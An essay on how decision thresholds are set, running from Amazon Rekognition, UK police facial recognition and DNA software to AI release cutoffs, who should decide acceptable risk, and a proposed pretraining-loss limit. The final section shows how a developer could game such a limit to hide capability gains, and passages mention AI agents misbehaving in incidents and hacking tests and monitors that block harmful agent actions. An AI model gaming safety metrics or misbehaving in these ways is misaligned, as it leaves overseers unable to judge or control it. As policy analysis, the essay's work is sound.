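In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a facial recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU searched 25,000 arrest photographs for each of the 535 members of Congress and got 28 false matches. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that nearly 40% of these were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. The ACLU had left Rekognition on its default setting, which accepts any match with a score of at least 80%.

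Matt Wood, who managed Amazon's AI business, replied in a post that an 80% confidence threshold suited many general purposes but was "not the right setting for public safety use cases", for which Amazon recommended 99%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reproduces part of the post. BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018) reports that Wood said the misidentification rate fell to zero at 99%.

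The ACLU could say that it tested the product as Amazon sold it. Anyone could buy the same service, and the test cost $12.33. Amazon could say that its documentation already recommended a 99% cutoff and that the customer controlled the setting. But Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) pointed out that nothing stopped police from using Rekognition however they liked.

The percentages probably added to the confusion. A score of 80% doesn't mean a match has an 80% chance of being right, since Rekognition gave all 28 false matches at least that score. Finding no errors at a 99% threshold doesn't mean errors can't happen, either. Even if Amazon had repeated the ACLU's 535 searches at that threshold and found none, the true error rate could have been as high as about one search in 180.

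Amazon's advice to police also changed. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares the company's statements over ten months. Amazon told the public that police should use only high thresholds, while privately encouraging police customers to use lower ones for investigations. When this came out, Amazon first defended the lower thresholds, then went back to recommending against them. It had also worked with police in Washington County, Oregon, on a system that listed the closest matches to a photograph, however low their scores were.

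A list like that can be reasonable if officers treat every name on it as a weak lead. But it was inconsistent for Amazon to help build it and also blame the ACLU for using an 80% threshold.

### Defaults as decisions

A company that sets a default cutoff decides for every customer who doesn't change it. Amazon knew that police were among its customers and could predict that some would never open the documentation.

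The maker of a general-purpose tool can't choose the best cutoff for everyone, but it can consider what happens when a careless customer keeps the default. A photo-sorting app with a 99% cutoff will miss some pictures of the user's friends, while police using an 80% cutoff may question an innocent person. A strict default therefore does less harm, and the app's developer can easily lower it. Amazon could also have offered no default and required each customer to enter a number, though a customer in a hurry might enter anything.

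Neither option stops a customer from deliberately choosing a low threshold. To prevent this, the maker needs a minimum that customers can't override, or a contract that it enforces. Amazon's later guidance still leaves the choice to the customer. AWS, its cloud computing business, recommends a 99% threshold for police and warns that even this doesn't guarantee a correct match.

### How British police choose a threshold for live cameras

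British police use facial recognition in two ways. Live cameras scan people in the street and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Retrospective searches compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV image, with photographs of people police have arrested.

Police forces choose their own thresholds for live facial recognition. Before the government began consulting on a new law in December 2025, PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* found that most forces used 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Essex and Suffolk used 0.55 with a different company's software. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, kept no record of these settings.

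Scores from two algorithms aren't comparable, so the Essex and Suffolk setting of 0.55 could be stricter than 0.64 on the other algorithm, even though it looks more lenient. Essex Police seem to have overlooked this. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, they said they would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally, but that figure came from tests of NEC's software, and Essex used Corsight's. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, later tested the Corsight software. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex paused its use of the cameras because of possible bias and worked with the supplier on an update.

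NEC couldn't have given its customers a single error rate for its software, because the rate depended on both the threshold and the number of faces the police put on the watchlist. In NPL's earlier tests at a threshold of 0.6, the software falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, Computer Weekly reported. Even a small reduction in the threshold mattered, because at 0.58 and below the software falsely matched Black people significantly more often than white or Asian people, according to ID Tech Wire.

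National guidance makes the police responsible for the choice. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) leaves a senior officer in each force to decide how many false alerts are acceptable, and suggests usually no more than one in 1,000 people scanned. Forces also have to work out how outside tests relate to their own system. To measure misses, they can put police staff on a special watchlist and have them walk past the cameras.

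Even a false-alert rate of one in 1,000 allows 50 false alerts in a crowd of 50,000. If ten wanted people are in that crowd and the cameras spot nine of them, 50 of the 59 alerts will be false. At a rate of one in 6,000, with the same nine people spotted, about eight of the 17 alerts will be false.

Suffolk Police allow a lower threshold in exceptional cases, such as a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack. This fits the earlier rule for choosing a cutoff, because in such cases a miss would do far more harm and the suspects are more likely to be nearby. Only the user can give this justification, since the software company doesn't know whom the police are looking for.

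### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

All police forces use the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million photographs, for retrospective facial recognition searches. The Home Office buys the search software, made by the German company Cognitec, and asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test it. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who weren't. Below, a false match means a search that returned somebody when the person sought wasn't in the database.

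| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, all groups | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 they were only about five times as common, but the software falsely matched far more Black women than it had at 0.80. Anyone who judged bias by the ratio alone could conclude that lowering the threshold had made the system fairer. Even at 0.90, the strictest setting, the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, but 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

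Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, when an NPL review told them that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey revealed this from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

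The forces' complaint is serious, because a lost lead can leave a rapist free. But the figures include every search that returned anyone, even the wrong person. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so the change would have removed results from about 10,500 of them. If one in ten of those results included the right person, police would have lost 1,050 good leads a month and avoided 9,450 searches that pointed only to innocent people. If half did, they would have lost 5,250 good leads. Police could have estimated the true share by rerunning searches from solved cases, where they knew the culprit, at both settings.

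NPL's results aren't enough to answer that question. Most of its test photographs were sharp and well posed, while CCTV pictures are often poor, so a high threshold would probably miss more real matches in police work than in the laboratory. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as NPL's, so the software has many more chances to make a false match.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL results says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In NPL's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

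The Home Office defended the system by pointing out that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every match. If those checks work, a low threshold does little harm beyond taking up officers' time. But NPL didn't test the human checks, and the Home Office's summary gives no error rate for them. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that matches were only leads, and that some acted on them without enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A user who relies on a later check to justify a lenient cutoff should have to show how often that check fails.

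Cognitec's own defence was that the Home Office was using old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes improvements in the company's newer algorithms. In late 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests. A year later, it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the replacement in 2027.

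Independent testing did little to protect the public while only the government and the police knew the results. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Two DNA programs and one sample

Some cutoffs affect the evidence before anyone sees a score. When a DNA sample is very small or mixes DNA from several people, laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed to it. Before the calculation, someone sets an analytical threshold, the height a signal must reach to count as possible DNA rather than background noise. In a weak sample, many real signals can fall below the threshold.

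Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which two programs analysed the same item. Both results supported the conclusion that the defendant hadn't contributed to the DNA, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of only 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. Thompson traced the difference partly to the programs' analytical thresholds and partly to how they modelled the mixture.

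That difference could easily decide a case. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the defendant's DNA is in the sample. A ratio of 24 against lowers those odds to about 42 to 1, while a ratio of 1.2 million against makes them 1,200 to 1 that the DNA is not in the sample.

Cybergenetics (2023), which makes TrueAllele, responded that both programs were right. It said that STRmix had received only about 10% of the data, too little for a conclusive answer. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson*, replied that the two programs had received different inputs and that their results became more alike when the inputs did. These replies defend the software well, but they also confirm that somebody's choice of settings had a large effect on the answer. Thompson proposed that laboratories vary the analytical threshold in real cases to see how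 much the result depends on it.

The case may be unusual. In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), researchers ran both programs on 48 mock samples. The programs agreed about 91% of the time on whether the evidence supported the claim that a person had contributed to a sample, opposed it or was inconclusive. Still, a defendant in the other 9% would want to know that a different program might have helped their case.

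### A division of labour

These disputes suggest that the maker of a tool should publish its error rates at several settings, the user should choose a setting and explain why, and an outsider should test the tool under the conditions in which it is used.

The maker can run far more tests than most customers can, so it is best placed to produce a table like NPL's, with separate figures for different groups. It should answer for the accuracy of those figures and for the default cutoff. It can't answer for conditions it knows nothing about, which is why AWS's *Rekognition face matching* recommends that customers test the service on their own material for each use.

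The user knows how good its pictures are, how large its database is and what will happen after a match. It should therefore answer for the threshold, and for still using old software when a better version exists. Ideally it would write down its reasons before it sees how many results a new threshold removes. If British police had agreed in September 2024 on how many genuine leads would be too many to lose, the reversal a month later would have been much easier to judge.

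The outside tester has to work with the user's actual system and publish the results. POGO wants a law requiring an independent body, such as NIST, to test systems before police use them, and it wants police to disclose their thresholds. In November 2026 the British government proposed independent bias tests, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. But William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, observed in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the government hasn't settled who would judge whether a particular use is acceptable.

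### Makers and users of AI tests

An AI developer can be either the user or the builder of a tool. It uses tests before release, some of which other organisations built, and after release it supplies a model that other businesses use.

| Role | Police facial recognition | Testing a model before release | Using a model in a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Cognitec, NEC or Amazon | Whoever built the test | The AI developer |
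| User | The police | The AI developer | The business |
| Outside tester | NPL | An evaluator such as AISI or METR | An auditor, if the business hires one |

Test builders also choose defaults, such as the 50% success rate used in METR's time horizon. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with important work would want a much higher rate, while someone worried about attackers might want a lower one, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds at a step of an attack 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer that bases its cutoff on the 50% figure has adopted METR's default, whether or not it suits the danger. Test builders could help by publishing results for several success rates and levels of effort.

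Businesses that use AI models make similar choices when they write instructions for them. In the hacking tests by Kouremetis and AISI, models misbehaved much less on average when the rules were more explicit. A business that writes careless instructions therefore accepts more misbehaviour, much as a police force accepts more false positives when it lowers its threshold. The developer could publish misbehaviour rates under several sets of instructions, including the short, vague ones that many customers will write.

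The same applies to safeguards. Suppose a developer sells a monitor that blocks suspicious actions by AI agents, and a business's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A strict setting blocks nine of the harmful actions and 2,000 harmless ones, while a lenient setting blocks four harmful actions and ten harmless ones. A bank whose agents can transfer money might accept 2,000 interruptions, but a company whose agents sort old photographs would not. Neither can choose sensibly if the developer tells them only that the monitor is on.

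### When the maker is also the user

The comparison works less well for dangerous capabilities, because the developer often fills both roles. OpenAI built Astra, wrote many of the tests, set the cutoffs and decided what the results meant. Amazon and the ACLU were separate organisations, and each had a reason to publish results that the other would rather not discuss. When one company with an interest in the outcome makes every choice, an unsuitable cutoff may never be discovered unless outsiders can repeat the test.

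For dangers such as biological weapons, the developer has to set a minimum level of protection that no customer can switch off. A police force's threshold mostly affects people in its own area or database, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon endangers everyone. If 999 businesses choose strong safeguards and one doesn't, an attacker needs only that one, and may even be that customer. The developer can't enforce a minimum once it has published the model's weights, so it has to settle the question of protection before publication.

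In both fields, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. A false facial recognition match harms an innocent person whose photograph happens to be in the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026. One of the people arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

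British police wanted a lower threshold because losing a lead hurts them directly, while outsiders suffer most from false matches. The reverse holds for an AI developer, who is hurt directly by false alarms while outsiders suffer most from misses. The police had no product to sell, so removing the profit motive wouldn't by itself make those who choose a cutoff give enough weight to harm to others.

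Someone wrongly stopped by police can find out why and challenge the stop. One London campaigner took legal action against the Metropolitan Police after a live facial recognition camera misidentified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes. But the victims of an attack planned with an AI model might never learn that the attacker used one, let alone which cutoff the model had passed. Lawsuits are therefore likely to put less pressure on AI developers than on police forces, so it is more important that someone outside the company examines the cutoff before the model is released.

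## Who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable?

Tests can show how strong the evidence of danger is, but someone has to decide how much danger to accept. At present, the developer usually decides for everyone. Outside evaluators, an industry standards body, government agencies or international bodies could make that decision instead, or share in it.

Ideally, whoever decides would know the model well, act quickly and have nothing to gain from a particular answer. They would also need legitimacy, meaning the people exposed to the risk have good reason to accept the decision, for example because they elected the government that made it. None of the candidates has all four qualities.

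| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Speed | Independence from developers | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Most complete | Hours or days | None | Weak |
| Outside evaluators | Good, if they get access | Days to months | Partial | Weak |
| Industry standards body | Good | Months to years | Partial | Moderate, if a government supervises it |
| Government agencies | Varies widely | Months, or faster with emergency powers | Stronger | Strong within their own country |
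| International bodies | Depends on their members | Years | Stronger | Strong for harms that cross borders, if states agree |

### Developers, and the harm they don't pay for

Developers know their models best and can act immediately on what they learn. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and a regulator is unlikely to act that quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that a careful company can raise standards elsewhere. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate.

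The main objection to letting developers decide is that they bear the losses from delays but not most of the harm their models could do. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that a miss harms society 90 times as much as a false alarm. The cost rule then puts the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

Now suppose the developer bears the full cost of a false alarm, through lost sales, but only one hundredth of the cost of a miss. To the developer, a miss is only 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Its cheapest cutoff is therefore

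(1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 10

Society would hold back an untested model, whose likelihood ratio is 1, while a developer considering only its own costs would release it. Such a developer would add safeguards only if it thought the model was more likely than not to be dangerous.

The next table applies this to the invented hacking test, counting losses as before for a thousand models, 100 of them dangerous.

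| Share of a miss the developer bears | Cutoff (likelihood ratio) | Chance of danger at which it holds back | Dangerous models it clears, out of 100 | Total loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 53% | 56 | 5,054 |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 16 | 1,571 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.2% | 4 | 700 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.1% | 2 | 646 |

Even if the company's scientists reported every score accurately and its executives followed the cost rule exactly, the company would still clear more than half of the dangerous models.

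The calculation also overstates the developer's cutoff in one respect and understates it in another. Users lose something when a useful model arrives late, so the developer doesn't bear the whole loss from a false alarm. If it bears a third, its cutoff falls from 10 to about 3.3. But a developer that delays may also lose customers to a rival, which hurts the developer much more than society, since the customers still get a model from somebody.

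### Liability, reputation and staff

Developers do bear some of the losses from a disaster, and even a modest share can make a large difference. In the table, raising their share from 1% to 10% eliminates about four-fifths of the avoidable loss.

In the essay that Mowshowitz discusses, Amodei says that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. He also says that liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

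Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth. If victims can prove the model's role in only one case out of five, the share the company can expect to pay falls to 2%, and the company's cutoff rises to 5. Insurance could make more money available to victims, but an insurer would have to estimate the same uncertain risks.

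Reputation influences developers partly through hiring. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic over other companies, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This gives developers a reason to adopt precautions that job candidates notice, although a candidate can't easily tell whether a test cutoff is too lenient.

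Staff can also push for caution from inside. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw later training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the letter. But the pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents misbehaved, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

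The letter asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary, so its signatories evidently didn't think pressure from staff was enough. Even a senior employee's opinion may not change a company's pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki made this argument in an essay published on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra.

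Regulators also have biases. The public blames an agency for a disaster it failed to prevent, but few people notice the benefits lost when it delays a product. Suppose a regulator gives false alarms only a tenth of their true weight. On the hacking test, its cutoff would be 0.01, and it would flag about 813 of the 900 safe models. The total loss would be about 818 units, more than 646 but far less than the 5,054 from the developer's cutoff.

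That comparison depends on its assumptions. Holding back all thousand models would cause a loss of 900 units and releasing them all would cause a loss of 9,000, so excessive caution can do only limited damage. If only 1% of the models were dangerous, holding them all back would be slightly worse than releasing them all, with a loss of 990 rather than 900. A government could also be too lenient, for example because it wants its own country's companies to win or to use the models itself. Moving the decision to a regulator therefore replaces one set of incentives with another, though voters and courts have more influence over a regulator than over a company.

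### Outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR have much of a developer's expertise without its sales targets. They can find mistakes that the developer missed or chose to overlook, as METR did when it noticed a missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Amodei wants legislation requiring AI companies to have embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

However, evaluators usually depend on the company's permission, which gives them a reason to be lenient if they want access again. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its Risk Report, although it didn't. Even government evaluators can depend on permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities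 before release, but say that its access has been under threat.

Guaranteed access would fix that problem, but it wouldn't give evaluators special authority to make value judgments. METR's staff may be better than almost anyone at estimating whether a model can do a researcher's job, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many months of delay to a medical discovery are worth a slightly lower chance of a terrorist attack. They could follow Jeffrey's advice to the vaccine laboratory by reporting the strength of the evidence and leaving the cutoff to someone else.

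### A standards body run by the industry

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on US financial self-regulation. The main such regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most firms selling securities to the public must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

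An AI version could combine the industry's knowledge with some public authority. It could pay salaries that attract people who understand the models, and update its rules faster than a legislature can pass laws. If every leading developer had to follow the same cutoff, none would lose customers by being careful. Suppose half the cost of a delay comes from customers switching to rivals. A shared cutoff would remove that half, so the cutoff in the earlier example would fall from 10 to 5.

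But a cutoff of 5 is still 50 times society's. A shared rule removes competitive pressure without making the companies pay for harm to outsiders. A body that the companies fund and govern could therefore agree on a uniform standard that is too weak, or one that is easy for them to meet but expensive for smaller competitors. Government approval of the body's rules would help only if officials understood them well enough to object.

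Established standards organisations are another option. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), of the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that developers' capability thresholds are vague, differ between companies and are hard for outsiders to verify. Pistillo wants bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US agency NIST to draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities a model would need before it could do something highly dangerous. Companies would then refer to it in their own safety frameworks.

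Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could begin by getting its members to agree on common components. That would at least let outsiders compare companies. Pistillo also quotes a useful British government recommendation that thresholds be worded so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has met them.

Formal standards take time because they depend on consensus. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was the latest public model when OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and that within about a year the company's newer models had dangerous capabilities the framework didn't cover. A committee that needs two years to agree on a list would have the same problem. It might do better to standardise how companies measure and report capabilities, because that changes more slowly than the tests themselves.

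A standard definition also doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Engineers can agree on how to measure a bridge's strength without deciding what chance of collapse is acceptable.

### Regulators and risk thresholds

Governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", which are limits on the probability and severity of harm itself. They still encourage companies to experiment with such thresholds until regulators are ready to set them.

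Under their proposal, a regulator or company first chooses the type of harm, such as economic damage from cybercrime, and states how much additional risk is acceptable. Researchers then build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to that harm. They use it to estimate which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds that developers test for before release.

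To choose the limit, the regulator has to weigh the possible harm against the benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues say that these are normative questions, so better testing can't answer them. A numerical limit makes the answers visible. A company that releases a model without a risk threshold still accepts an unknown amount of risk.

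Older industries provide precedents, including the one-in-a-billion limit in American aviation and the British limits for nuclear plants. The closest precedent is American nuclear regulation, where officials use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate, roughly as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. Regulators of older industries have also considered more than total harm. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and the US nuclear regulator has consulted the public about its thresholds.

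The objection that Koessler and colleagues take most seriously is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. In aviation, confirming a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours by counting failures would take about three billion hours without one. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from how often individual systems fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, and either can keep the aircraft flying, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI researchers don't have comparable figures for the steps between a chatbot's answer and a biological attack.

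In the invented biology example earlier, the amount of help a model could give under a fixed limit on extra deaths depended on how many people a successful attack was assumed to kill. If a regulator set only the limit, whoever estimated that death toll could still decide how much help was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A regulator that sets a risk threshold therefore also needs to approve the main assumptions, or at least require companies to use a common set.

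Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This is a sensible compromise, because even a rough limit on risk can reveal a badly set capability threshold. If every plausible set of assumptions implies thousands of extra deaths a year, the capability threshold is too high, even if nobody knows the exact number. When plausible estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the regulator has to use judgement.

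### Britain's offer of expertise without authority

AISI has more technical experience than most government bodies, but it doesn't want to be this kind of regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it offered to work with developers on best practice and said it was not seeking to impose requirements. Its work could later inform formal standards. AISI explained that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during model development.

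Offering advice makes sense for an institute that needs companies to show it unreleased models. Companies may share more with an adviser than with an official who could stop a release, and the institute can revise advice more easily than Parliament can amend a law. But a developer can ignore advice when following it would be expensive, which is also when the developer's own cutoff is most likely to be too lenient.

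*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks. The list also includes the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity. Parliament could set the acceptable risk, AISI could advise on what it implies for tests, and a separate regulator could enforce the result. AISI could then keep cooperating with developers, though they might become more guarded if its findings could lead to a ban.

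### What experts told the Oxford survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about many of these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (44%) responded to at least some of the 98 statements between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The team also ran a public consultation.

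Participants generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They were also concerned that conflicts of interest might lead companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Most thought a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when a model exceeds a threshold.

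They agreed much less about the thresholds. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what role limits on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) should play. They also did not agree on what a company should do after exceeding a threshold, apart from disclosing it. This is a large gap, because a threshold that only requires disclosure constrains a company much less than one that stops a release.

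The result is evidence against leaving the whole decision to developers, but it is weak evidence about who should make the final decision. It is easy to agree that several groups should take part, but if a company on a panel wants a cutoff of 10 and a consumer group wants 0.1, somebody has to decide between them. Fewer than 130 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds, and an OECD policy network may be more favourable to governments than other experts are. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, so the questionnaire may have suggested that they were. Schuett had co-written the proposal on risk thresholds a few months earlier.

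The survey is also more than two years old. Participants answered before any developer had declared a model Critical, and before Anthropic found that its models could remain in a "zone of ambiguity" for months. Someone who favoured shared decisions in 2024 might now worry more about speed, or trust companies less.

### International bodies

An attacker in one country can use a model from another, so a government that approves a release accepts some risk on behalf of foreigners who have no vote. This is the best argument for an international limit. Such a limit would also make it harder for companies to avoid stricter rules by moving to the most lenient country. Koessler and colleagues cite international organisations for aviation, shipping and nuclear energy among the bodies that require or recommend risk thresholds in their industries.

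AI has no organisation with similar authority. The nearest equivalent is a network of government institutes, founded in 2024, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It works on how to evaluate models. Governments would find it much harder to agree on how much risk to accept.

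China isn't a member. Pistillo notes that 17 Chinese developers made voluntary safety commitments in 2024, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines", so there is some common ground. But a binding limit would require countries to let foreigners check models they regard as strategically important. An international body could more easily start with a common way to measure capabilities, which governments could use to set their own limits in the meantime.

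### Pachocki's common limit

Companies could also try to agree on a limit among themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki published figures that AI companies usually keep secret and suggested using them to compare developers and inform common safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross certain limits until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

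Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers then give it text it hasn't seen and calculate

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39. If it improves to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these examples. Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so a measure of prediction also measures the underlying progress.

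The measure gives companies a number, whereas their current thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful". It also showed that progress had accelerated. Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

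The proposal received some support outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for releasing the data to its own disadvantage and called on other developers to do the same. He quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on. But the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might partly be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

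### Kaplan's reply, and how to game the loss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of common measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

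| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it plausible that current pretrained models are good enough for companies to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If they are right, a loss limit could fail to prevent the development that was most important to stop.

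A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so assigns a probability of zero to any token containing it. Since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test would make the model's average loss infinite, and the model would comply with any limit.

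Auditors would notice that trick, but a smaller one could be enough. The gap in loss between GPT-4.5 and o3 is about 0.027. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, a developer could close that gap by making the model about 15 times less confident in the right answer on one token in every 100. At the recent rate of progress, this would hide about two months of improvement. The developer might do this by leaving some kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching them to the model later.

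Some changes would affect the figure even if nobody intended to cheat. Suppose one company's software divides a passage into 100 tokens and another's divides it into 120. If both models have a total loss of 90 on the passage, the companies will report average losses of 0.90 and 0.75 per token, even though the models predict it equally well. Measuring loss per character would solve this, and a third party could give every company the same test. But Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might also train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, and it could be unclear whether this was gaming or ordinary research.

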